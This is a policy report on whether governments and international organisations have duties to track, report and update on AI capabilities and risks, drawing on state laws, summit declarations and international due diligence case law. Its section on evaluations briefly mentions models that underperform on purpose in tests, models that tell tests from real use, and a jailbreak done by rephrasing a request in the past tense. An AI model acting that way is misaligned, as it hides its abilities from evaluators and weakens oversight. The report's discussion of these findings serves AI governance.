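# The duties of governments and international organisations to keep up with AI capabilities and risks

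## What does it mean for public bodies to keep up with AI?

Governments and international organisations make more and more decisions about artificial intelligence (AI), such as whether a ministry should use it, what a company must do before selling it, and how to respond when it causes harm. To decide well, they need to know what current systems can do and how those systems go wrong, and this knowledge goes out of date within months. A growing number of laws, mandates and declarations therefore give public bodies duties to gather this knowledge and pass it on. This report covers those duties. It discusses the duties of companies that build AI only as a source of what public bodies know.

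"Public bodies" includes state bodies and international organisations. State bodies are ministries, agencies, regulators, institutes and parliaments that act for a country, a state within it, or the European Union (EU). International organisations, such as the United Nations (UN), are bodies that several states have set up or given a mandate.

### Frontier models and how to test them

Most of the duties concern *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. General-purpose models handle many kinds of task, from writing code to answering medical questions. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) describes frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". That standard changes whenever someone releases a better model. Companies need to know whether a law applies to them,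 so legislators have tended to use a *compute threshold*, a legal cutoff based on the number of operations used to train a model. *California SB 53* (2025), the state's law on frontier AI, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, while the EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" from 10^25, a tenth as much.

*Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI* (Bello, 2026) points out that computing power is only a proxy for ability. That proxy may be getting less reliable, because developers can now improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer while it answers, which adds nothing to the computing power counted in training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey guided by over 100 experts, warns that this may make current thresholds based on training computing power less effective.

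To learn what a model can actually do, someone has to test it. An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. These can give quite different answers for the same model. It may be able to plan a cyberattack and still refuse nearly every request for one, and the refusals may fail once a user changes the wording. (Researchers have got past safety training merely by putting a harmful request in the past tense.)

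One well-known capability evaluation comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Its staff give AI agents software tasks, record how long each task takes a human expert, and score a model by the length of task it finishes at least half the time. Bello reports that in May 2026 METR scored an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at about 17 hours, or two working days. This is slightly above the 16-hour limit beyond which METR says its current tasks give unreliable results.

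Such scores are probably safer to read as a minimum than as a measurement of what a model can do. OpenAI, another leading developer, calls its own evaluations "a lower bound", since testers find only what they look for and manage to draw out. In experiments, models have also underperformed on purpose, and Bengio and colleagues find that models now more often distinguish a test from real use. Competent testers can also reach opposite conclusions. Researchers at Fudan University concluded in 2024 that certain models from Meta and Alibaba had crossed a danger threshold for copying themselves, but Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested the same models and found that none had. An authority that must state what AI can do is therefore estimating, often from tests that someone else designed.

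### Why developers know more

Developers know much more about their models than public bodies do. They know what data they used, which safety problems turned up during development and how the model did on internal tests, and they never disclose much of this. Some of their reasons are legitimate, such as protecting trade secrets or keeping a model secure. Outsiders cannot simply repeat the work, because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. They also may not see the best models, since Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. For example, an internal model produced the more than 700 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026.

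Outsiders can seldom tell how wide the gap is, but two documents from November 2026 give some idea. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on extensive access to non-public data to judge how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concerns the company's August report on its models. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had read a private version of the report, and an authority with only the public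 version would have had far less information on which to base its own view.

Some lawmakers have taken this imbalance as their starting point. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) sets out California's approach in detail. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and state bodies have the power to check the claims. Companies must also send the state *incident reports*. An incident report generally notifies an authority that an AI system has caused, or nearly caused, serious harm or has escaped control, though each law has its own list of what counts.

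### Three duties, and the power to act

"Keeping up" can refer to several duties. A *duty to track* requires a public body to gather knowledge of what AI systems can do and what risks they pose, and to keep that knowledge current. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) distinguishes measurement, which reduces uncertainty about a question, from monitoring, which repeats the measurement to detect changes, and tracking needs both. A *duty to report* requires the body to pass the knowledge on to a parliament, the public, another agency or other states. A *duty to update* requires it to review rules, definitions or thresholds when the knowledge changes.

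A public body could meet one of these duties and neglect the others. An intelligence service might follow AI closely but share what it learns with only a few people. A ministry could report to parliament on time every year but only restate what companies have published. A legislature could revisit its compute threshold every two years without having learned anything in between.

None of the three includes the power to act on what a body learns, for example by changing a rule, fining a developer or blocking a model. An *AI safety institute*, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, usually has no power to regulate. California's legislature considered giving the state's Attorney General the power to make rules under SB 53. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the final version instead has the Department of Technology make recommendations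 to the legislature. By contrast, New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, gave rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

A regulator with the power to block dangerous models but no duty to look for them can leave that power unused for years without breaking any law.

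### Five questions for any duty

Legislatures have long imposed reporting duties, mostly on subjects other than AI, and these are a good guide to what a working duty contains. *Congressionally Mandated Reports* (2020), from the US Congress's research arm, the Congressional Research Service, identified 3,359 requirements to report to Congress in the laws of the 2017–2019 Congress. Most specified the report's contents, the official or agency responsible, the recipient, the deadline, and whether the report was due once or repeatedly. Only some set a consequence for failing to report. These features give five questions to ask about any duty: who owes it, what it covers, how often it must be met, to whom it is owed, and what happens if the body fails to meet it.

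A clause might read, "The agency shall report each year on new AI capabilities." The word "shall" makes the clause binding, but it may settle less than it first seems to.

The clause assigns the duty to an agency, whereas American statutes typically assign duties to an official, most often a cabinet secretary. The larger difficulty is that the clause binds only the agency. If a developer declines to share its internal test results, the agency must still write its report, but without those results.

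The subject matter is even vaguer. "New" could mean new since the last report or new to the public, and "AI capabilities" might or might not include those of models a company uses only in-house. Read strictly, the phrase covers only what models can do, not what they tend to do or how well their safeguards hold, so a report that never mentions risk would comply. A digest of company announcements would also comply, because the clause does not require the agency to test anything.

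A duty to report every year is clear only about how often to report, and unless it sets a date, the first report could arrive in January or December. A year may also be too long. Between the first two editions of the International AI Safety Report, in January 2025 and February 2026, the programming tasks that AI agents could reliably complete grew from those that take a human under 10 minutes to those that take about half an hour. One alternative is to tie the deadline to an event, such as thirty days after a model passes a specified level of ability. But the Congressional Research Service warns that legislators find such deadlines harder to police when they cannot easily observe the event, and with AI the event may well take place inside a company.

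The clause doesn't name a recipient, so the report could go to a minister and no further. Even a report addressed to the US Congress as a whole generally goes to a single committee in each chamber, and agencies may not have to publish what they submit unless the statute explicitly requires it.

Finally, the agency faces no consequences if it never reports, which is a common weakness. Congress has no complete list of the reports it has demanded or received, so it is hard to tell whether an agency has complied. Occasionally Congress restricts an agency's funds until it reports. In one defence act, it barred the Army from spending more than half of the funds for upgrading a type of vehicle until the Army had delivered its strategy for the upgrade.

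A drafter could fill all these gaps. The clause might name the agency's director, require tests of unreleased models, set two dates a year, send the results to named committees and the public, and withhold part of a budget until they arrive. But every addition takes up agency staff time, and details in this field go out of date quickly. If a clause from 2025 had required the agency to use METR's task-length score, models would have passed the top of its scale by May 2026. It seems wiser to specify the people and dates exactly and leave the choice of measure open to revision.

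### How strongly a duty binds

The same words can bind a public body firmly, loosely or hardly at all, depending on the kind of document they appear in. *Binding law* leaves the body no choice. For example, California's Department of Technology must, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, assess recent developments and recommend whether to update the legal definition of a frontier model. A *mandate that leaves discretion* gives a body a task or an authority and lets it decide whether to act. California's Office of Emergency Services, for instance, must review incident reports from developers but "may" review those from members of the public. A *political promise* has no legal force, and the best-known example in this field is the Bletchley Declaration.

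These boundaries are less firm in practice. A reporting requirement in a US congressional committee's report does not bind an agency, as the same wording in a statute would. The Congressional Research Service's *How Are Reporting Requirements Submitted to Congress?* explains that agencies may comply anyway to stay on good terms with the committee. Binding requirements can also be withdrawn. In 2025 the US government revoked an order that had required developers to report models above a set amount of computing power. Even without an AI statute, states may have duties under international law, such as *due diligence*, the duty to take reasonable care that activities under their control do not harm others.

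The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England on 1 and 2 November 2023; New Zealand joined in October 2024. They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of AI risks, "sustaining that understanding as capabilities continue to increase", and to develop "relevant public sector capability". This is close to a duty to track, but it does poorly on the five questions. The signatories owe it collectively, so no particular body is responsible for it. It covers "AI safety risks of shared concern" and sets no interval, recipient or penalty. On the second day, a smaller group of ten states and the EU met AI companies and, in a statement that the UK government published as *Safety Testing* (2023), recognised the importance of bringing governments and developers together.

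The summit led to the International AI Safety Report, now in its second edition, which has an advisory panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The report makes no policy recommendations by design. The Declaration does not oblige any government to act on the report's findings, and nobody would have legal grounds to complain if the series stopped.

### How the idea arose

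People wanted governments to follow AI systematically before today's models existed. A 2018 US law set up a commission to review advances in AI and report on them repeatedly. In 2021 Whittlestone and Clark called for a standing government capacity to measure and monitor AI, with a focus on commercially available systems rather than company secrets. The Bletchley summit brought the issue to world leaders in 2023. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and US states then passed their own laws on frontier models. California passed one in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026. The UN appointed a scientific panel of 40 experts, whose preliminary report went to governments at a first global dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, as UN News recounts in *'The science is here'*. By late October, signatories from 29 countries and the European Commission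 had backed a call by Finland and Norway for an institution that could convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Bello welcomes the call but argues that states cannot act together on a threshold they have not jointly defined, or one that a model has crossed without their knowledge.

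## Why make keeping up a duty, and what speaks against it?

A case for a legal duty to keep up with AI has to explain both why governments need to know more and why they would do too little to find out if left to themselves. The need alone does not justify a duty, because a government that wants the knowledge can usually just pay for it.

### What governments failed to notice

Whittlestone and Clark argued in 2021 that governments needed to keep up with AI because its progress had repeatedly surprised them. Their examples were face recognition sold by firms such as Clearview AI, deepfake videos, biased image and language systems, and recommendation systems that radicalise people. All of these had been in research and development for well over a decade, and researchers had published test scores along the way. Governments collect inflation figures and traffic counts all the time, but they mostly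 learned about AI by convening experts now and then, which was too slow.

Whittlestone and Clark proposed measuring what AI products already on the market do to people, and following research closely enough to see new abilities coming. NIST, the US standards agency, had shown in 2019 how product testing could work. It tested more than a hundred face recognition systems and found that their performance differed significantly between demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark wanted such results continuously, not just from an occasional audit. To follow research, governments could count papers by field, track scores on standard tests, and estimate from published papers how much computing power each advance took. If work on attacking software jumped, for example, a government might spend more on defending software.

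Governments could contract out some of the technical work, such as reading new papers for breakthroughs. But they should decide for themselves what to measure, and keep the combined datasets, search tools and indexes in-house. That would make the results more likely to reach policymakers, and it would give governments staff who understand the technology.

Five years later, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information. Most were fairly well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in testing models and verifying what companies tell them. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The assessment would have missed any secret work, so some governments may know more than it suggests.

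Whittlestone and Clark also predicted that if governments built nothing, companies would release harmful products that governments had no tools to deal with, surprised lawmakers would write hurried and imprecise laws, and private interests would pay for measurement that suited them. The last prediction best matches the present. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), companies largely design the safety evaluations of their own models, and government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

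The 2021 proposal would leave company secrets alone. That is harder to defend now, because developers keep stronger systems in-house than the ones they sell, and a government that looked only at products on sale would miss them.

An agency that relies on companies to give it more access has a reason not to upset them. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, point out that voluntary cooperation depends on goodwill, and that the companies that share most may not be typical. They also warn that governments have sometimes promised companies in other industries full secrecy in return for safety data, and that conflicts between commercial interests and public safety followed.

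A duty to report could make this dependence worse. An agency that must deliver a report every January needs the companies' data more than one that can skip a year, and the companies know this. The obvious remedy is to give the agency a power to demand information along with the duty. A 2017 law, for example, lets Britain's Office for National Statistics require businesses to answer its surveys. Even with such a power, Stein and colleagues note, an agency has to know enough to ask for the right information.

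### Evidence that arrives too late

Governments deciding whether to wait until the risks are clearer face what the United Nations panel calls the evidence dilemma. Policymakers can decide now without enough scientific evidence, or wait for the evidence and find that it is too late to intervene. When UN Secretary-General António Guterres launched the report, he told governments "do not wait", UN News reported.

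The pace of change supports the argument to some extent. The panel reports that top scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be especially hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months, and a law can easily take longer than that to pass.

The argument is also easy to overuse. If evidence always came too late, there would be little point in gathering more, and governments could justify almost any rule by saying they couldn't wait for proof. The panel, however, calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and recommends harder, more realistic tests and continued measurement after a model's release.

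Tracking can shorten the time between a change in AI and the moment a government learns of it. It can't make the effects on society appear sooner, or guarantee that they will be easy to interpret, even with excellent statistics. For example, the panel cites American data in which employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% in relative terms, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages.

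### Losing the ability to act

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes the argument from timing further by asking whether governments could still restrain AI development if they later concluded that they had to.

The argument starts from the point that governments have a much better chance of controlling a dangerous model before anyone trains it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, and most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, which inspectors could find. Once trained, the model can run on a few chips. The files of the top downloadable models come to about one terabyte, small enough to copy easily, and nobody yet knows how to prove that every copy has been deleted.

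The computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability also falls each year, by a factor of between 3 and 60 according to estimates Barnett cites. If a model needs 10^26 operations today, the threshold in California's law, then two years later developers could match it with about 10^25 operations (10^26 ÷ 3²) on the slowest estimate, which is the EU's threshold, or about 3 × 10^22 (10^26 ÷ 60²) on the fastest, far below either threshold. A government that doesn't follow this rate cannot tell which abilities its threshold still covers.

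Barnett describes fifteen developments that could make restraint harder or impossible, and rates five of them as almost impossible to reverse. These include continued progress in training methods and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. To keep the option open, governments should track:

- stockpiles of AI chips, at home and abroad
- the production of new chips
- what AI systems can do, especially whether they can automate AI research
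- incidents
- progress in other countries.

Developers would have to report on their models' capabilities, on incidents and on their hardware. Inspectors might even work permanently inside the companies, as US Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors do at nuclear power plants.

How persuasive this argument is depends on whether restraint could ever be worth its drawbacks. Barnett describes the burdens of acting today as relatively small, but the recommendations include limiting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips, and those buyers may consider the burden larger. Tracking what models can do is easier to defend, because a government that rejects the rest of the plan still needs that information to write any sensible rules.

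Barnett sees no clear points of no return, so governments may learn that they have crossed one only afterwards, even if they track AI carefully. Barnett concludes that they should act early, but a sceptic could conclude that nobody should have a legal duty to measure what they can't measure well. Barnett concedes that benchmarks often miss important abilities, that it is difficult to get from a test score to a level of risk, and that setting clear red lines is harder still.

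This objection is strong against a duty to act when a model reaches a fixed score, but much weaker against a duty to monitor capabilities and report both the findings and how uncertain they are. A legislature about to write a test into law needs to know that the test is unreliable. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) proposes a similar approach, in which public institutions would permanently monitor capabilities, including how long a model can work alone and how reliable it is in each field. They would not rely on any single forecast, so their rules would have to work whether progress slowed, continued or sped up.

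### Warning before an ability spreads

In June 2024, researchers who had interviewed 66 experts proposed an early warning system for the United States. It would cover *dual-use capabilities*, meaning abilities that pose a serious risk to security or public safety but may also help defenders. For instance, a model that finds unknown software flaws can help criminals break in or help engineers fix them first.

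The design borrows from how security researchers report software flaws. Anyone who discovers such an ability, whether a developer's staff, an outside tester or a government evaluator, would report it to a coordinating office in government. The office would sort the reports and pass the important ones to agencies and companies able to respond. The aim is to give them as much time as possible before hostile actors learn of the ability or get a model that has it.

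The researchers illustrated this with an invented case. Partway through training, a company finds that its model has become much better at hacking critical infrastructure. It tells the coordinating office, which alerts the federal cybersecurity agency. Over the following year, the government and the company use the model to find and repair flaws, and when a hostile state attacks with a similar model, the attack does little damage. The researchers estimated that the office would need about 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports, most of which would at first come from five to ten companies.

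Several experts worried about risks that build up in small steps. Suppose a model succeeds at a type of attack 10% of the time, and each of the next ten versions adds five percentage points. No version looks alarming compared with the one before, but the last succeeds 60% of the time. A duty that applies only after a sudden leap might never apply. The researchers therefore wanted a permanent working group for each type of risk to track small improvements, although they admitted that experts disagreed about when such close monitoring would become necessary.

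Companies may dislike a system like this because they fear that officials will leak trade secrets or that a worrying result will damage their reputation. Stein and colleagues add that data on where customers use AI could reveal gaps in the market to competitors. If definitions are vague, a company that is afraid of breaking the law may report everything and give the coordinating office more paperwork than it can handle.

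A legislature can limit these burdens. The 2024 proposal would give companies a single office to deal with and a standard form. The main developers already test for dangerous abilities, so reporting the results seems unlikely to slow them down much. Collecting data from thousands of smaller businesses would be harder to justify, and Stein and colleagues suggest that governments begin more cheaply, by gathering reports of harm that are already public. Whittlestone and Clark would add that companies also suffer when governments fail to keep up, because governments caught by surprise pass hurried laws.

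### When knowing more is dangerous

Another objection is that accurate knowledge could itself increase the danger. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, each tempted to skimp on safety in order to win. In the model, having more teams, more hostility between them and, to the researchers' surprise, information about one another could all increase the risk of disaster.

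Later work makes the result less one-sided. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* uses a formal model to compare races in which capabilities are unknown, known only to the competitor that has them, or public. In the model, revealing capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous. Competitors who discover that they are far apart compete less, since the leader can be careful without much risk of losing and the other has little hope of catching up. If they discover that they are close, both have a reason to shorten safety tests, because a few weeks might decide the race. A later version of the work, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, applies the analysis to states racing to deploy a dangerous military technology and finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly increases the chance of winning.

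*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) examined whether people choosing between safe and unsafe development respond mainly to the level of risk, their own taste for risk, or their position in the race. Those who fell behind took more risks. A laboratory game is very different from government decision-making, but the result suggests that news of falling behind needs to be handled with particular care.

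This counts against part of what Whittlestone and Clark proposed. They wanted governments to compare countries' strengths in AI and identify fields in which to keep a lead, and such a ranking could encourage a race. A duty to track risks and safeguards doesn't require ranking countries. Governments already watch their rivals through intelligence services, so a duty to report may mainly change who else sees the results. Barnett hopes that the United States and China could build trust by telling each other where their large data centres are and what their internal models can do. If the race models are right, that exchange would ease the race when one side is far ahead, but might intensify it when the two are level.

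A state could also misuse what it learns. Whittlestone and Clark's list of abilities to follow includes software that recognises the same pedestrian from one camera to the next. Tracking that ability is as useful for surveillance as for understanding the technology. The UN panel warns that AI lets governments as well as businesses monitor whole populations. Stein and colleagues raise the risk that criminals could learn from published incident reports.

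Keeping sensitive findings within a small group protects them from criminals but makes it harder to check what the state does with them. One compromise is to have a parliamentary committee review them in private. The 2024 researchers suggested that the US government could also credibly signal to other countries that it would not turn a newly found ability into a weapon. Neither measure removes the risk that a state will misuse the findings, and in a country without an independent parliament or courts, a duty to track AI may benefit the security services more than the public.

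### What a duty adds to discretion

Governments can do nearly everything described so far without a legal duty, but they can also stop. Whittlestone and Clark observed that projects at think tanks and companies may be short-lived, and that functions the law gives to government are more likely to last. The kind of law also matters. The early warning proposal built on the executive order on reporting that the US government revoked in 2025. Its designers had warned that the order's legal basis was weak and urged Congress to pass a statute. A president cannot repeal a statute alone, although an unwilling government can still carry one out slowly and badly.

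A duty also strengthens an agency's case for funding. The same researchers noted public concern that NIST, which housed the US AI Safety Institute, had too little money for the institute to do its job. A statutory duty doesn't guarantee funds, but officials can point out that the law requires the work, and optional work is usually easier to cut.

The other benefit of a duty is that others can check whether a minister has fulfilled it. It is hard to say when a minister who is only allowed to study AI risks has failed to do so. But if the minister must report by 1 March, a committee can ask for an overdue report on 2 March, and in some countries a court might order the minister to produce it.

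Officials under pressure may check only that a report exists, because judging its quality is much harder. The United Nations panel sees this problem across AI governance. It counts more than 40 types of instrument, from laws to codes of ethics, and finds that they rarely measure real-world effects. Some measure only inputs, such as money spent or training courses held. The panel warns that governance may become symbolic without effective measurement.

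Whittlestone and Clark worried about a similar failure, in which a government funds a measurement body that has no connection to decision-makers. They recommended starting with small pilot projects, each designed around a clear policy need and specific officials who would use the results. Experience in other fields supports them, since reporting seems to help most where an institution can act on it. Stein and colleagues report that incident reporting in healthcare works best when it leads to standard corrective actions, and that investigations by transport safety boards have sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries.

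A legislature can reduce the risk of box-ticking by tying the report to a decision that someone has to make. California's yearly review of its frontier model definition does this modestly. The Department of Technology could still recommend no change every year, but it would have to tell the legislature so.

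## Does international law already oblige states to follow new risks?

No worldwide treaty requires states to keep up with AI. However, courts have gradually extended an old rule of international law on cross-border harm to include a duty to find out about risks. Lawyers disagree about whether this duty covers AI. If it does, it binds every state, including those without an AI law.

### Reasonable care over private activity

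Under international law, a state is not normally responsible for what private companies do. If a factory poisons a river that flows into the next country, the poisoning does not count as the government's own act. But the government may have broken its own duty to take care, called due diligence, if it could have controlled the factory and took no reasonable steps to do so.

*Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, traces the due diligence rule to the Island of Palmas arbitration of 1928, which linked a state's sovereignty over its territory to a duty of reasonable care. In the Trail Smelter case of 1941, fumes from a Canadian smelter had damaged land in the United States, and the tribunal held that no state may let its territory be used in a way that causes such damage in another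 state if the injury is serious and the evidence clear. The best-known version of the rule comes from the 1949 Corfu Channel judgment of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court. After two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, the Court held that a state must not "allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights.

UNIDIR draws two conditions from that judgment. The state must have known of the potential harm, and it must have had a real chance to prevent or reduce it by reasonable action. The ICJ later held Iran responsible for failing to protect the American embassy in Tehran because both conditions were met.

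A state can meet the duty and still fail to prevent the harm. *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), an advisory opinion from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, concerns companies that mine the deep seabed under a state's sponsorship. The sponsoring state has to "deploy adequate means" and "do the utmost" to get the company to obey the rules, but it does not have to guarantee that the company will.

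The ICJ explained what such efforts involve in its 2010 Pulp Mills judgment, on Argentina's complaint about mills that Uruguay had authorised on their shared river. A state must adopt appropriate rules, enforce them with some vigilance, and monitor what public and private operators do. The judgment also requires an advance assessment of any industrial project that might do significant harm across the border, so a state has to look for problems as well as respond to them.

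A state may be responsible for failing to assess a risk even if no harm follows. In 2015 the International Court of Justice found that Costa Rica had broken international law by building a road along a river on the Nicaraguan border without an environmental impact assessment, although Nicaragua had failed to prove significant harm.

### Why the standard rises with knowledge

ITLOS called due diligence "a variable concept". Measures that were once good enough may become "not diligent enough" as scientific or technological knowledge advances. The standard also rises with the risk. Prospecting for seabed minerals is generally less risky than exploring a deposit, which is less risky than mining it, so the sponsoring state must take more care at each stage.

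A government can therefore fall below the standard by leaving its rules unchanged while the science advances. This is close to a duty to update the rules, although no clause sets a date for reviewing them.

Two later opinions applied the idea to climate change. In 2024 the same tribunal held that states must base their measures against marine pollution from greenhouse gases on the best available science. It called the standard of care "stringent" because the harm could be serious and irreversible, according to IISD's *ITLOS Clarifies State Obligations under UNCLOS in Relation to Climate Change*.

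In its July 2025 advisory opinion on states' climate obligations, the International Court of Justice held that due diligence requires states "to actively pursue the scientific information necessary" to judge how likely and how serious a harm is. This is the closest that general international law comes to a duty to follow new risks. The Court also endorsed an earlier finding by the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea that a state fails in its duty if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks", so states cannot use scientific uncertainty as a reason to wait. The care required depends on both the probability and the severity of the harm, so a disaster may require as much care as a more likely but minor harm.

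The Court accepted that states could use general procedures to assess many small sources of emissions, but wanted separate assessments of particularly significant projects. A similar division would suit AI, with regular monitoring of the whole field and individual tests of the most capable models.

The opinion also contains a weaker duty to report. States need to pursue technical cooperation and share knowledge, and they must sometimes notify and consult other states about planned activities that create a risk of significant harm. Neither duty has a timetable. International law also lets each state decide which ministry does the work, so a parliament may have no official to hold to account.

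How much a state must do depends on its means. If a state lacks the capacity to obtain scientific information or act on it properly, its failure to take preventive measures may not be a breach. The Court expects more from states with strong economies and institutions, and limited means cannot justify undue delay. Few of the states that host leading AI developers could argue that they lack the means to act.

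Climate change was an unusually easy case in one respect, because the Court could rely on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose reports it treated as the best available science, and it considered the risk "indisputably established". Some environmental treaties also provide for regular scientific review. The closest equivalents to the IPCC in AI, the International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel, are much younger, and experts still disagree about the most serious risks. A court would therefore probably require less preventive action from states on AI, but it would have no similar reason to relax the duty to seek information, which matters most when the evidence is incomplete.

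### Does the rule reach AI?

Both climate opinions concern the environment, and some AI harms, such as an agent breaking into a computer network, are not environmental. Advisory opinions carry great weight, but they don't bind states. To apply the rule to AI, a court would have to accept that states owe each other a general duty of care, and that the environmental cases are examples of it.

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts that clarifies and develops international law, has been working on this question since 2025, when it took up the topic of due diligence. It received a first report in 2026 from Penelope Ridings, the member in charge (United Nations, *Due diligence in international law*). In a lecture announced by the LCIL International Law Centre Podcast, Ridings asked whether the International Court of Justice had made possible a general duty not to harm other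 states' rights and interests, or had left due diligence as a standard that applies only where another rule already creates an obligation. Governments were due to begin debating the report on 26 October 2026, and Ridings had asked them for examples of their practice.

Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence*, warned fellow members of the Commission against simply treating environmental law as the template for other fields. A study group of the International Law Association had already tried to find a method that worked across fields, and had to give up. But Oyarzábal supports a broader reading of the duty of due diligence on one point. Since the nineteenth century, the duty has covered risks that a well-run government ought to have noticed, as well as those it knew about. As technology gives states better ways to find things out, they can less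 easily claim that they could not have known about a risk.

The closest existing practice is in cybersecurity, where states have been cautious. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts online, but made this a voluntary norm. A second group added in a 2021 report that a state has the necessary knowledge if it is aware of the activity or has been notified of it in good faith. According to UNIDIR, the report calls for states to take feasible steps to detect and stop such activity, but does not require them to monitor everything on their networks.

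Some scholars believe binding law already goes further. Coco and de Souza Dias (2021) argue that due diligence requires states to do their best to prevent, halt and redress cyber harms that they know of or could foresee. Opponents reply that custom becomes law only when enough states follow a practice because they believe the law requires it, and that few states have said so about cyberspace. The opponents have the better evidence on what states have accepted, since governments that wanted a binding rule could have refused to call the norm voluntary. Still, nothing in Corfu Channel limits its rule to mines or ships. A court would probably find that a state may not knowingly shelter a harmful AI agent, but whether it would require states to look for such agents is much less certain.

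Writers on AI mostly hedge in the same way. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, by staff of the non-profit Partnership on AI, says that international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they allow companies to develop and deploy AI agents. The duty would cover malfunctions as well as misuse, and would protect companies and individuals abroad as well as foreign governments. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) finds that researchers have studied how to prevent AI harm much more than who is responsible afterwards, particularly when the harm crosses borders.

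*Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (2026) raises the more basic objection that due diligence depends on identifiable human intent, which may be missing when software acts by itself. This doesn't seem right. Nobody at the Trail smelter intended to damage American farms, but the tribunal still held Canada responsible. Due diligence concerns the care the government took, so it can apply whether the immediate cause is a person, a smelter or a program. Intent would matter more in a criminal trial of one of the developer's engineers.

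### The duty to protect life

Human rights law creates a similar duty towards people. States must not violate rights themselves and must protect people from others, including from dangers to their lives that the authorities know or should know about.

The leading European case is Öneryıldız v. Turkey, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2004. In 1993, methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul, and the resulting landslide buried nearby homes and killed 39 people. Experts had warned of the danger almost two years earlier. The Court held that the authorities knew or ought to have known of a real and immediate risk to the residents, and that they had violated the right to life by failing to act. It also held that states need rules for licensing and supervising dangerous activities, and emphasised the public's right to information about them.

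An AI regulator that received a credible warning about a particular system and did not act on it would be in a similar position. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues more broadly that states must protect people from catastrophic AI harms. It adds that a state's failure to protect civilians from killings by non-state actors, which might include AI, can "in some cases" violate international law.

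The Istanbul authorities had a report about one tip and could see the houses below it. A warning that some future model might help someone make a weapon does not identify the model or the victims, so a court might well find the risk too general to be "real and immediate". Human rights treaties also mainly protect people under a state's jurisdiction, and Just Security again says only that the duty "arguably" extends to people abroad.

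### Reviews of new weapons

Governments have a more specific duty when a new weapon uses AI. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions on the laws of war, applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon or method of warfare. The state must determine whether using it would break international law in some or all circumstances.

Unlike due diligence, the duty to review new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I has a clear trigger, but it covers only a state's own weapons. The article doesn't require a government to examine a commercial model until its armed forces want to use it. The Protocol doesn't require states to publish their reviews, and the United States has never ratified it, although the Pentagon reviews weapons under its own policy. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) reports that no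 state has publicly reviewed an AI cyber weapon. Some may have done so in secret, but outsiders can't check.

AI also makes it harder to say when a review is complete. A review of a missile stays useful as long as the design stays the same, but a supplier may update a model every few weeks, and users may discover abilities that the reviewers missed. To comply in substance, a state would have to repeat its tests after major updates. Boutin's *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* (2022) argues that states can be responsible before they deploy a system, if they fail to ensure that it complies with international law while developing or buying it. A defence ministry therefore has a legal reason to demand evaluation results before it signs a contract.

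### The Council of Europe's convention

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the first binding international treaty devoted to AI. Its sponsor, the Council of Europe, is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU.

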